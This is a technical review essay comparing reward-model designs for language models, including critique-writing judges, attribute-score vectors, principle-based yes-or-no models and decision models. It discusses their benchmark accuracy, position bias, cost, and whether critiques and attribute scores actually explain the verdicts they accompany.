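*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, which reads a prompt with one or more responses. The model writes principles for judging them, then a critique, and then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. With two or more responses, the model receives a reward of +1 if the response labelled best has the highest score, and −1 otherwise. For the two summaries, it might write principles about accuracy and length, point out A's wrong figure, and score A 5 and B 8, which would earn +1. It would also receive +1 if it gave the same scores but wrote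 a critique praising B's tone.

The principles seem to help DeepSeek-GRM, whose average over several benchmarks fell from 69.9 to 67.5 without them. But *C2* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a judge trained to reason without written criteria fell from 55.0% to 52.8% when it had to write its own.

DeepSeek-GRM can also judge the same responses many times and add up the scores. Its average rose to 71.0 with 32 judgments, and to 72.8 when a second reward model picked out the more reliable half of them. The second model, a scalar reward model, was trained to predict whether a judgment's verdict matches the label. The most accurate version of DeepSeek-GRM therefore relies partly on scores that come with no explanation.

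The reward model in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares exactly two responses. Following its instructions, it first classifies the task as reasoning or ordinary chat. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution. For chat, it writes a list of weighted criteria, justifies them, and compares the responses using quotations. In both cases, it then chooses response A or B. The reward is +1 if its choice matches the label and −1 otherwise.

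RM-R1 assigns weights to its criteria, but no formula combines them into a total. It could give coverage 70% of the weight, find that A covers more, and still choose B. If the label is B, that judgment receives the full reward.

Chen and colleagues also created RM-R1's first training examples by giving stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the labelled choice and asking them to justify it. They trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 of these justifications before reinforcement learning, at least in the versions built on ordinary instruction-following models. Liu and colleagues saw a risk in this kind of data because their own model's critiques sometimes took shortcuts when they told it which response was best, especially on reasoning tasks.

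### What the reward can't distinguish

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for these judges spreads credit evenly over a judgment. The judge writes several judgments of the same pair. Each judgment's weight is its reward minus the group average, divided by the standard deviation, and it sets how strongly training reinforces or discourages every word of that judgment. If six of eight judgments choose B, the labelled answer, each of the six gets a weight of about +0.58 and each of the other two gets about −1.73. If one of the six chose B for a false reason, training makes that false reason more likely too.

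Rewarding only the verdict can still improve the reasoning, because sound reasons should lead to the right verdict more often than unsound ones. This works well in mathematics, where a faulty argument rarely produces the right answer by luck. Luck is much more likely to produce the right verdict when there are only two responses to choose between. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 gave the right verdict with a flawed critique 44% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 26% of the time. They called a critique flawed if it had too little in common with what human annotators had written, so these figures measure rationale consistency, not faithfulness.

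Several designs from 2026 try to reward the reasons as well. Wang, Wang and colleagues add a bonus for matching human critiques. *R-Align* (2026) gives a reward only if the verdict is right and a second model approves the reasoning behind it. *Judging the Justification* (2026) compares judgments that reach the same correct verdict and trains the judge to prefer the better argued one. Its definition of a bad argument includes false evidence, overlooked issues that matter to the decision, and a verdict that contradicts the judge's own assessment. These designs should make critiques better arguments for the verdict, but a good argument may still not be what led the judge to its verdict.

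ReVeR, by Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, changes the procedure itself. One model writes the criteria after seeing only the prompt, so it can't tailor them to a favoured response. Another judges each response separately and can run a short program to check things like word counts. The criteria are either hard rules, scored 0 or 1, or principles, scored from 0 to 100. If a response satisfies $h$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar p$, the reward is

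$$S = h + \frac{\bar p}{101}$$

The second part is always below 1, so the principles only affect the ranking of responses that satisfy the same number of hard rules. For the summaries, suppose the hard rules are "under 100 words" and "all figures correct," and coverage is the only principle. A fails both rules and gets 100 for coverage, for a total of 0.99. B passes both and gets 75, for a total of 2.74. The total is computed, and a program can check the word limit.

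Liu and Wang also avoided training on justifications of a known answer. A larger model wrote their examples without access to the labels. They used the labels only afterwards, when they discarded the 27% of pairs where the model's scores did not favour the preferred response or its output was invalid. They then tried reinforcement learning on the model that writes the criteria, rewarding criteria that led the judge to the labelled choice. Accuracy rose, but the criteria agreed less well with experts' criteria.

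### The critique is not the only path to the verdict

In all three designs, the model still has the response in its input when it produces the verdict. CLoud's reward head takes the prompt, the response and the critique as input. A generative verifier outputs "Yes" or "No" given the same three texts, and RM-R1 chooses between two responses with both in its input. The verdict can therefore depend on parts of the response that the critique leaves out, as well as on the critique itself.

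Two hypothetical CLoud-style models write the same accurate critiques of the two summaries, noting that A is too long and has a wrong figure and that B leaves out a finding. Each model's reward is the sum of a part that comes directly from the response and a part that comes from the critique, though a real reward head may not separate so neatly. The last column shows the reward after swapping the critiques but not the responses.

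| Model | Summary | Directly from the response | From the critique | Reward | Reward after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| First | B | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Second | A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Second | B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Before the swap, the two models produce identical critiques and rewards, so an observer can't tell them apart. The first model's preference for B comes mostly from the response itself, perhaps only from its being shorter, so the model still prefers B after the swap. The second model relies mainly on the critique, so its preference reverses.

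Even the second model may not use the reasons in the critique. Its reward head could base the reward on how negative the text sounds, and so give the same reward if "misstates one figure" became "misspells one name." *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) warns that, in subjective evaluation, a judge's written reasoning often justifies a biased decision instead of causing it.

The evidence is mixed on whether CLoud's rewards depend on its critiques. It lost accuracy after training on borrowed critiques, which suggests that the reward head uses the text. But when Liu and colleagues rebuilt CLoud on another language model and averaged over eight critiques, its score rose by only 0.3 points. They said the main reason was that the rewards hardly varied "even though the critique has changed a lot." The critiques may have differed in wording but agreed on how good the response was, or the reward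 may have come mostly from the response.

A designer could close the direct path by hiding the response from the part of the model that gives the verdict. The mathematics behind Critic-RM starts from just such a model. It writes the probability of a preference as

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sum_{z^+,\,z^-} p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid z^+, z^-, x)\; p(z^+ \mid y^+, x)\; p(z^- \mid y^-, x)$$

where $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the critiques. The first factor depends on the prompt and the critiques but not on the text of the responses, so the responses could affect the preference only through what the critiques contain. The reward head that Yu and colleagues actually trained, however, reads the response followed by the critique, which reopens the direct path.

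If the verdict were based only on the critique, it would lose everything the critique omits. For example, the phrase "leaves out one finding" doesn't specify whether that finding was a footnote or the main result.

ArmoRM's total has no such direct path. For a given prompt, it depends on the response only through the attribute scores, although those scores can be mislabelled. ReVeR's total also depends only on the scores for its criteria. But the judge reads the response while it writes an explanation and a score for each criterion, so an explanation may still omit what determined its score.

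### Critiques for a reader and critiques for a score

Some critic models write critiques for people and never produce a reward. Yu and colleagues mention CriticGPT, a model trained to point out problems in code, and Ankner and colleagues note that its developers trained it on people's preferences between critiques. Such a critique succeeds if it helps the reader find a real fault. "The summary gives 40% where the report has 14%" is more useful than "misstates one figure" because it shows the reader where to look. The vague version may work equally well for a reward head, as long as it moves the reward in the right direction.

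A critique written for a score can still be useful to a reader. Yu and colleagues gave critiques from several models to a small language model and asked it to correct its answers to reasoning problems. With Critic-RM's critiques, about 74% of the corrected answers were right, compared with 67% when the critiques came from the Llama model Critic-RM started from. The critiques evidently contained information about real errors, but the experiment didn't test whether Critic-RM's own rewards depended on that information.

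## Accuracy on reward benchmarks

Attribute scores need ratings, and critiques take time to write. Either would be easier to justify if it made verdicts more accurate. Reward benchmarks can test whether it does, but they grade only the verdict, so a model can score well with a poor explanation or none.

### What the benchmarks contain

RM-Bench has 1,327 prompts on chat, mathematics, code and safety, each with right and wrong responses. The wrong chat responses are correct GPT-4o responses with factual errors inserted, as *Patterning in Practice* describes. For mathematics and code, known answers and unit tests determine which response is right. The right response to a harmful safety prompt is a refusal, but a refusal is wrong if the prompt only sounds harmful, such as a question about killing an enemy in a video game.

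RM-Bench also varies the style of the responses. On easy pairs, the right response is longer or more heavily formatted. On normal pairs the styles match, and on hard pairs the wrong response is longer or more heavily formatted. A model that rewards length and formatting does well on the easy pairs and badly on the hard ones.

The overall score is the average of the four domain scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues mention RewardAnything, a reward model whose developers seem to have averaged over all the prompts instead. Mathematics has the most prompts and RewardAnything is good at mathematics, so its developers reported 86.4%, whereas the benchmark's formula gives 83.1%.

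JudgeBench tests whether a judge can pick out the correct answer to a hard question. The Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page lists 350 pairs of responses on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The same language model wrote both responses in a pair, as *FastGuide* (2026) notes, so a judge can't succeed by recognizing which model is generally better.

A judge that compares two responses must choose the correct one in both orders to get credit. If it guesses at random each time, it scores 25%, and if it always picks the response it reads first, it scores zero. A model that scores each response separately makes the same choice in both orders, so guessing gets it 50%. A trained judge that compares responses can therefore score below 50%. For example, *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports 42.0% for J1, a generative model with 8 billion parameters.

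RewardBench 2 averages scores across six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (staying on topic) and ties. About 70% of the prompts are previously unused questions from real users, so models are less likely to have trained on them. In the instruction-following domain, each prompt has a constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u," and a program checks which responses obey it. The 100-word limit on the summaries would be a constraint of this kind. The ties domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and that gap should be larger than the differences in score among the right answers.

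Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 responses, and found a correlation of 0.87 between the models' scores on RewardBench 2 and the quality of the responses they picked. In reinforcement learning, however, reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% gave similarly good results, as long as they suited the language model being trained. A lead of a few points therefore matters more for choosing among finished responses than for training a model.

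### The best results so far

*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared scalar, multi-attribute and generative models on all three benchmarks. The table combines some of its figures with those from *Skywork-Reward-V2* and from Wang, Zeng and colleagues. The figure for OpenRS, the system described in *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), comes from *reward modeling*, Wizwand's listing of published results. All figures are percentages.

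| Model | Parameters | Output | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (40 million pairs) | 8 billion | One number | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |
| URM | 8 billion | Attribute scores | 73.9 | 72.0 | 64.1 |
| QRM-Gemma-2 | 27 billion | Attribute scores | 76.7 | 65.9 | 57.5 |
| DRM-Multi | 8 billion | Attribute scores | 65.6 | 68.8 | 58.6 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | Attribute scores | 66.5 | 67.7 | 53.2 |
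| DeepSeek-GRM | 27 billion | Critique and scores | 64.4 | 72.4 | 63.0 |
| RLBFF reasoning model | 32 billion | Reasoning, then yes or no | – | 86.2 | 81.4 |
| OpenRS | – | Criteria and a computed total | – | – | 93.3 |

A scalar reward model still holds the record on RM-Bench, and OpenRS leads JudgeBench by about ten points. The highest RewardBench 2 score in Wizwand's listing was 92.1%, so Skywork-Reward-V2 no longer leads that benchmark. Of the two trained generative models in the table, RLBFF's scores well above DeepSeek-GRM on both RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The multi-attribute models are well behind on all three benchmarks.

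Small differences in such a table mean little, because papers can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists ArmoRM at 59.7% on JudgeBench, 6.5 points above the figure from Wang, He and colleagues. Rankings also depend heavily on the benchmark. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges on JudgeBench, the original RewardBench and a benchmark of conversations, and some judges' ranks differed by as many as 14 places between benchmarks.

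OpenRS combines features of both formats. An LLM judge with no special training compares two responses, notes how they differ and writes weighted criteria for that pair. It then gives each criterion a score $v_k$ from −2 to 2, and ordinary code outside the judge computes the total:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Compared with summary A, summary B might score +2 on the word limit (weight 3), +1 on correct figures (weight 3), and −1 on coverage (weight 2). The weighted average is $(6+3-2)/8$, or about 0.9 in favor of B. Jia and colleagues improved the general instructions for writing criteria by testing edits on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, none from the benchmarks.

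Those instructions may matter a good deal, because criteria that a judge writes unaided can lower its accuracy. *C2* found a small drop, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) reports a similar one on RewardBench 2. When judges used their own rubrics, accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.3% for a judge with 4 billion parameters and from 55.9% to 54.4% for one with 8 billion.

### No direct comparison of the two formats

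Nobody seems to have used the same base model and data to train both a model with a fixed score vector and a model that writes critiques. The comparison between the formats is therefore indirect, and the weak results of multi-attribute models in the table could be due to their age, data or format.

Comparing ArmoRM with FsfairX, a scalar reward model, is a little more informative because the two share ArmoRM's frozen parameters. ArmoRM beat FsfairX by more than five points on the original RewardBench. Wang, He and colleagues report that it also leads by 3.6 points on RewardBench 2, but trails by 4.0 on RM-Bench and 3.4 on JudgeBench. So the attribute scores and the data behind them gave no general gain in accuracy over a single score.

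Wang, He and colleagues built DRM-Multi, which keeps ArmoRM's frozen parameters and its ratings on 19 attributes but replaces the linear layer with a small diffusion model. The diffusion model refines random noise into 19 scores, and the reward is the average of those scores over 32 runs. Over the whole set of tests, DRM-Multi averaged 66.2% against ArmoRM's 62.3%, though most of that gain came from a single benchmark outside the table. Attribute ratings can therefore achieve more than ArmoRM's results show.

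In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained STEP-GRM, a generative reward model that writes criteria, compares the responses on each one and then gives a verdict. With 8 billion parameters, it scored 75.7% on RM-Bench, higher than every scalar model they compared it with. They did not include Skywork-Reward-V2, whose version built on the same base model, Qwen3-8B, scored 82.6%. On the original RewardBench, that version scored 93.7% and STEP-GRM scored 87.2%.

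This doesn't show that the single number is the better format, either. The Skywork model was trained on 26 million pairs, while Chen, Zhao and colleagues used about 35,000 examples. The models have the same base, but a difference in data that large could easily outweigh any effect of the format.

Their experiment also shows why accuracy can't be used to measure the quality of an explanation. They first trained a model to imitate another model's evaluations, then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the verdict. On human-labelled pairs, the share of correct verdicts rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but the share of correct judgments on individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

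### Turning written feedback into yes-or-no answers

RLBFF, a September 2025 study by Wang, Zeng and colleagues at NVIDIA, provides the best-controlled evidence on whether named criteria improve accuracy. It started with the written-feedback part of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset, which has 40,821 prompts with two responses each. Up to three people wrote a paragraph of feedback on each response.

A language model, DeepSeek V3, turned each paragraph into a list of principles. For each principle, the model had to quote the supporting passage and state whether the response satisfied the principle (yes, no or partially). For example, if a person wrote that summary B "gets every figure right but leaves out a finding," the model might return "accuracy of information: yes" and "completeness: no."

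Most of the work went into discarding principles. Wang, Zeng and colleagues removed those whose quoted passage did not appear in the feedback, and those marked "partially," since nobody could tell whether that meant 10% or 90%. They also removed "helpfulness," because the annotators used it for the overall quality of a response. (HelpSteer2's helpfulness score has the same problem, but there it remains on the list of attributes.)

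Finally, they kept a principle only if every other annotator had named a similar one. A second model measured similarity, so that "correctness" could match "accuracy." This cut the total from 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. Merging matching principles left about 33,000 training examples, with 1,414 distinct principles. Over half of these have one-word names, and clarity, accuracy and relevance are the most common.

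Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the original feedback. A majority agreed with the principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases.

A model trained on these examples turns its yes-or-no answer about one principle into a reward. Like a score vector, this reward gives a number for a named quality, but the qualities aren't fixed, so a user can write a new principle for each prompt.

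Wang, Zeng and colleagues built two such models and compared them with an ordinary scalar (Bradley–Terry) model trained on the same prompts and responses, but using overall preferences instead of principles. The scores are again percentages.

| Model | Base model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 | under 0.1 seconds |
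| One-token principle model | Llama-3.3-70B | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 | under 0.1 seconds |
| Reasoning principle model | Qwen3-32B | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 | over 10 seconds |

### What naming a principle adds

The one-token model and the Bradley–Terry model have the same base and neither writes any reasoning, so the difference between them comes from the principles and the yes-or-no labels. On RM-Bench, nearly all of the gain is on the hard pairs, where accuracy rose from 64.2% to 80.5%. On the easy pairs, it fell from 89.2% to 85.5%. Both changes would make sense if naming a quality made the model rely less on length and formatting, which help on easy pairs and hurt on hard ones.

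ArmoRM's scores don't give the same protection. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that ArmoRM's accuracy falls from 80.4% on easy pairs to 55.8% on hard ones, despite the subtraction for verbosity. Several scalar models from the same period did worse, dropping by more than 40 points, but at least one did better.

Part of the gain from principles depends on choosing the right one for each test. Wang, Zeng and colleagues selected a principle for every category of both benchmarks, such as "correctness of answer" for mathematics. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category instead, the one-token model's score on JudgeBench fell from 76.3% to 70.9%, or 19 pairs out of 350. That left it only 2 points ahead of the Bradley–Terry model. On RM-Bench, its lead over that model fell from 5.1 points to 3.4.

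Some of the principles would be hard to choose in practice. The principle was "safety compliance" for RM-Bench's harmful prompts and "compliance with prompt instructions" for prompts that only sound harmful. Choosing between these two requires deciding whether the model should refuse, which is most of what the safety prompts test.

The principle for JudgeBench's reasoning questions was "ethical compliance," a name that doesn't describe what makes an answer to a reasoning problem correct. Yet the model got 74.5% of these questions right with it, compared with 69.4% with "accuracy of information." The difference is about five questions, so it may be luck. If it isn't, the model's "ethical compliance" reward measures something other than ethics. Either way, the principle's name would mislead users about what the model had judged.

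The gain also shrinks with a smaller base model. With 8 billion parameters, the one-token model beat its Bradley–Terry counterpart by only 1.1 points on each benchmark.

### What written reasoning adds

The reasoning model scored 2.6 points higher than the one-token model on RM-Bench and 5.1 points higher on JudgeBench. Both used the same training data, but the reasoning model was built on Qwen3-32B, which already reasons in writing, and the one-token model was built on Llama-3.3-70B. Wang, Zeng and colleagues did not report a one-token model built on Qwen3-32B, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from the reasoning.

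The base model could explain much of the reasoning model's gain. Malik and colleagues found that reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged mathematics better than some built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The reasoning model's largest gain on RM-Bench was also in mathematics, where its score rose from 81.9% to 92.0%, while its chat score fell from 85.3% to 80.4%.

Still, the pattern of gains is consistent with reasoning being helpful. On JudgeBench, accuracy rose by about 11 points on reasoning questions and 10 on coding, but by less than one on knowledge. Working through a problem can reveal which answer is right, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned. The pattern is similar when OpenAI's o3-mini, a general model that reasons at length, is compared with Skywork-Reward-V2. At its highest effort setting, o3-mini scored 89.8% on reasoning questions,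 against 78.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2, but only 67.5% on knowledge questions, against 79.9%.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues also used the reasoning model to train Qwen3-32B as an assistant. Its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of mostly mathematics and coding problems, rose from 44.0% to 55.6%. Training with the Bradley–Terry model raised it only to 47.5%. This comparison may overstate the value of reasoning and principles, because the reasoning model had the same base as the assistant, while the Bradley–Terry model was built on Llama. Malik and colleagues had found that a mismatch between model families can spoil this kind of training.

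### Why the order reversed on PrincipleBench

RM-Bench and JudgeBench mostly test whether a response is correct. Wang, Zeng and colleagues made PrincipleBench to cover other qualities. It has 487 pairs of responses and seven principles, including clarity, relevance, lack of repetition and completeness. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one response satisfied a principle and the other didn't.

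Every generative model they tested scored below every scalar one. The best generative model, their own, scored 83.8%, and the worst scalar model scored 87.5%. RM-R1, which had reached 83.9% on RM-Bench, scored 73.9%.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that this comes from how developers train reasoning models. Most generative reward models start from models trained to get mathematics, code and logic right. Their reasoning may therefore focus on whether an answer is correct, even when the task is to judge repetition. Their reasoning model did score far lower than the one-token model on absence of repetition (82.1% against 100%) and on relevance (79.7% against 94.9%).

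This can't be the whole explanation, because the reasoning model was also worse at judging factual accuracy, scoring 84.0% against 89.4%, and a model that gave too much weight to correctness should do well on that. Another possible cause is that a model's answer is usually fixed by the time it finishes its reasoning. It may then give "Yes" nearly the same high probability for two responses that differ only in degree, which makes the comparison between them unreliable.

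PrincipleBench is also a weaker test of following principles than its name suggests. The Bradley–Terry model chose the response that satisfied the principle 89.5% of the time without ever receiving the principle. The one-token model, which does receive it, got only about ten more pairs right. In most pairs, the response that satisfies the principle must also be the better one overall, so a model can score almost as well by judging general quality alone.

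### Position bias and cost

Some of the generative models in these comparisons lost points because the order of the responses affected their verdicts. RewardAnything, which reads the responses together, chose correctly on 77.1% of JudgeBench pairs when the correct response came first, but on only 65.1% when it came second. Its official score is 62.6%, the share of pairs it judged correctly in both orders. It judged about 51 pairs correctly only when the correct response came first, and about 9 only when it came second.

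Running the same judgment again doesn't expose this bias. Norman and colleagues found two judges in commercial use that gave highly consistent verdicts on repeated runs and still had a severe position bias. Such a judge makes the same mistake every time, so a developer has to swap the responses to find it. (They found very little bias toward longer answers in any of the 21 judges, at least with the one set of instructions they used.)

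RLBFF's reasoning model avoids position bias by evaluating one response at a time, as scalar reward models and ArmoRM do. The bias therefore comes from comparing responses side by side rather than from writing critiques.

Writing takes time, however, which matters in reinforcement learning because the reward model has to judge every response that the language model produces. Judging 100,000 responses one after another would take less than 3 hours at 0.1 seconds each and more than 11 days at 10 seconds each. Developers can run many judgments in parallel, but they still have to pay for the computation. The reasoning model also took longer to train, at 512 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 24 hours for the one-token model.

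Judges that compare responses in pairs also have to make many comparisons, since eight responses to a prompt form 28 pairs. OpenRS reduces this to seven by picking one response at random and comparing each of the others with it.

### Judges that return probabilities instead of explanations

In 2026, companies began to offer decision models, which read a text and a set of criteria and return a probability for each permitted answer, with no explanation. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tests two such models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, against three inexpensive LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The LLM judges reason before answering and return an explanation with each verdict.

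Rao and Callison-Burch gave all five judges the same criteria and the same 5,003 judgments to make, then compared the results with human labels. The material came from seven benchmarks, divided into nine sets, and included essays, medical advice and chemistry answers. They compared each of the two decision models, Jev and the Decider, with three LLM judges on every set, which gave 27 comparisons per model. Jev was significantly more accurate in four comparisons and significantly less accurate in four, while the Decider was significantly more accurate in eight and significantly less accurate in five. The other differences were not significant, which doesn't always mean that the judges were equally good.

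The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long. Giving them more reasoning effort, or replacing them with the same companies' more expensive models, did not change the overall result. These results show that a judge can often match an LLM judge's accuracy without writing anything. They don't isolate the effect of writing an explanation, because the judges are different models with different training.

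One of the nine sets contains replies from HelpSteer2, with human ratings on the dataset's attributes. A baseline that gave fixed ratings regardless of the reply matched the human rating 60.0% of the time. Jev scored 48.6%, and the three LLM judges scored between 39.2% and 54.6%. Only the Decider beat the baseline, with 63.1%. A model that reliably picks the better of two responses may therefore still be poor at predicting human attribute scores.

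On the items where Jev made its most confident errors, 96.0% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figure was 86.5%, against an expected 48%. Rao and Callison-Burch had expected judges that work so differently to make different mistakes.

This limits what a developer can gain by using both kinds of judge together. A developer could let a decision model handle the cases where it is confident and pass the rest to an LLM judge. Even with the best threshold for passing cases on, this combination was at most 2.7 points more accurate than the best single judge. It saves money, but when an LLM judge agrees with a confident decision model, the agreement adds little evidence that the verdict is right, however convincing the LLM judge's explanation.

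## Whether attribute scores explain the verdict

A score vector can explain the verdict by breaking the reward into named parts, but only if the reward is actually computed from those scores and each score measures the attribute it is named after.

### The argument for score vectors

The argument has three premises:

1. The reward depends on the response only through the attribute scores.
2. The weights on the scores are visible.
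3. Each score measures what its name says.

If all the premises are true, the scores and weights show exactly why one response earned a higher reward than another. Calculating the reward from the scores with a formula guarantees that it depends only on those scores and that the weights are visible. But no formula can guarantee the last premise, that each score measures the attribute it is named for.

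For example, suppose a formula weights correctness at 0.5, completeness at 0.2 and instruction-following at 0.3, and ignores verbosity. In the first table of scores for the two summaries, A had 2, 4 and 1 on these attributes, and B had 4, 3 and 4. A's total is therefore 2.1 and B's is 3.8. Correctness adds 1.0 to B's lead of 1.7, instruction-following adds 0.9, and completeness subtracts 0.2.

Swapping the names "correctness" and "completeness" while leaving every number and weight in place changes no rewards, for these summaries or any others, so the model's benchmark accuracy and any language model trained with it also stay the same. But the explanation is now that B won mainly by being more complete, although it was less correct. Both claims are false, since B leaves out a finding and gets its figures right.

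Someone has to compare an attribute's scores with the responses to find out whether the attribute is named correctly, because neither a benchmark score nor a check of the arithmetic can show this.

Each ArmoRM score predicts ratings that people or GPT-4 gave under the same name, which is evidence that the score is labeled correctly. The strength of that evidence depends on how distinct the ratings are. HelpSteer2's helpfulness and correctness ratings are so closely correlated that a score fitted to one would predict the other almost as well. If a developer swapped those two labels, comparing the scores with the ratings would barely reveal the mistake.

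### Verdicts that don't follow from the scores

When a judge writes its overall verdict separately, the verdict may not follow from the attribute scores. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) measured how far such verdicts follow from the scores. It used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions on which a judge compares each model's answer with a baseline model's. The judges compared the two answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Each judgment had five levels, from one answer being much better to the other being much better.

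Feuer and colleagues then tried to predict the verdicts from the criterion scores. For judgment $i$, with criterion scores $f_{i1}$ to $f_{i5}$ and overall verdict $o_i$, the simplest version is

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

The regression fits the weights $\beta_j$ to all the judgments, and $\epsilon_i$ is the part of judgment $i$ they don't predict. A second version adds the square of each score and the product of each pair, in case a criterion matters more when the score on another is low. Feuer and colleagues use *schematic adherence* to mean the share of variance explained by the version that fits better.

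| Judge | Explained by a weighted sum | Explained with squares and products | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.3% | 73.8% | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 51.8% | 55.4% | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 45.9% | 48.1% | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 36.9–37.6% | 39.4–40.0% | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 26.0% | 29.2% | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 6.8–10.1% | 9.5–12.6% | 87.4–90.5% |

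When DeepSeek-R1-32B judges without reasoning, its five attribute scores predict almost nothing about the verdict it gives with them. The scores were somewhat more predictive when the judges reasoned first. These models are fairly old and mostly small, and newer judges' verdicts may match their scores more closely.

A serious objection to reading the unexplained part as a failure is that the prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion should count for the task and its subject. The weights were therefore supposed to vary, and one regression over all the questions can't capture that. Suppose a judge decides half of the questions purely on correctness and the other half purely on style, and that the two scores vary independently and by the same amount. Every verdict follows exactly from the scores, but the regression gives each criterion a weight of one half and explains only 50%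 of the variance. With five such criteria, each deciding a fifth of the questions, it would explain 20%.

The objection is weaker if the scores rise and fall together, because then it hardly matters which one the judge relies on. With a correlation of 0.93 between correctness and style, the regression in the first example would explain over 96% of the variance. Feuer and colleagues report rank correlations above 0.93 between most pairs of criteria. If those describe single judgments, shifting weights can't account for much of the unexplained variance. But they may describe rankings of whole models, in which case the scores in single judgments could be much less closely related and the objection would still stand. They also defined a version of their measure that fits separate weights to clusters of similar questions, which would be a better test, but their main figures come from the single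 regression.

Missing scores also complicate the figures. When the software couldn't find a score in a judge's reply, it recorded a tie. This happened in about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's judgments in the two main settings without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini. These ties could raise or lower the figures overall, because a reply with some scores missing adds noise to the regression, while one with all of them missing becomes a row of ties that is easy to fit.

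Even if the objection is entirely right, the scores don't explain the verdict to a reader. The judge would be following its scores, but with weights that change from question to question and that nobody else can see, so the second premise would fail instead of the first.

Even a high figure wouldn't prove that the scores produced the verdict, because a judge that forms an overall impression and then fills in five scores to match would also get close to 100%. Averaging can also hide gaps between the scores and the verdict. When Feuer and colleagues converted the judgments into a leaderboard of models, the criteria explained essentially all of the variance in the rankings. But reinforcement learning uses rewards for individual responses, where those gaps don't average out.

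*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the part of the verdict that attribute scores don't explain as a bias of measurable size, $\sqrt{1-R^2}$, where $R^2$ is the schematic adherence. This bias is about 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and up to about 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The paper's method shrinks the judge's scores towards a central value and adds random noise, which limits how much a measured bias is likely to change the result. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method makes the evaluation reflect its uncertainty more accurately, but it doesn't identify the missing reasons for a verdict.

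### Computing the total outside the judge

A more direct remedy is to discard the stated verdict and calculate one from the scores. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, provide some evidence for this from planning trips for groups of travelers who want different things. The judge estimates how well a plan serves each traveler and decides how much each traveler counts. The weights apply to travelers rather than attributes, but the arithmetic is the same.

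Zheng and colleagues wrote 60 travel plans and made 55 variants of each by changing the order, formatting or wording without changing the plan. A good judge should give all variants of a plan the same score. One of their judges, Gemini 3 Flash, always gave identical text the same score, so any difference between variants had to come from the presentation. In one case, discussing the travelers in a different order raised its score from 3.5 to 5.5 on a 10-point scale.

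They then had this judge write a weight $w_i$ and a satisfaction score $u_i$ for each traveler, and calculated the total. The weights shifted between variants, although the request and the travelers were the same. With $\bar w_i$ as a traveler's average weight over the variants, the shift changes the total by

$$\Delta R = \sum_i (w_i - \bar w_i)\, u_i$$

The effect is larger when the satisfaction scores are further apart, and the same would be true of attribute scores. If a judge moved 0.1 of weight from correctness to completeness, A's total would rise by 0.2, because A scores 4 for completeness and 2 for correctness. B's total would fall by 0.1. If each summary's two scores were equal, the change would have no effect.

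To see how much the shifting weights mattered, Zheng and colleagues kept the judge's satisfaction scores and replaced its weights with equal ones. The variance between variants fell from 0.96 to 0.72 for groups of eight but hardly changed for groups of two. Fixing the weights therefore removes some instability, but most of the variance comes from the scores themselves.

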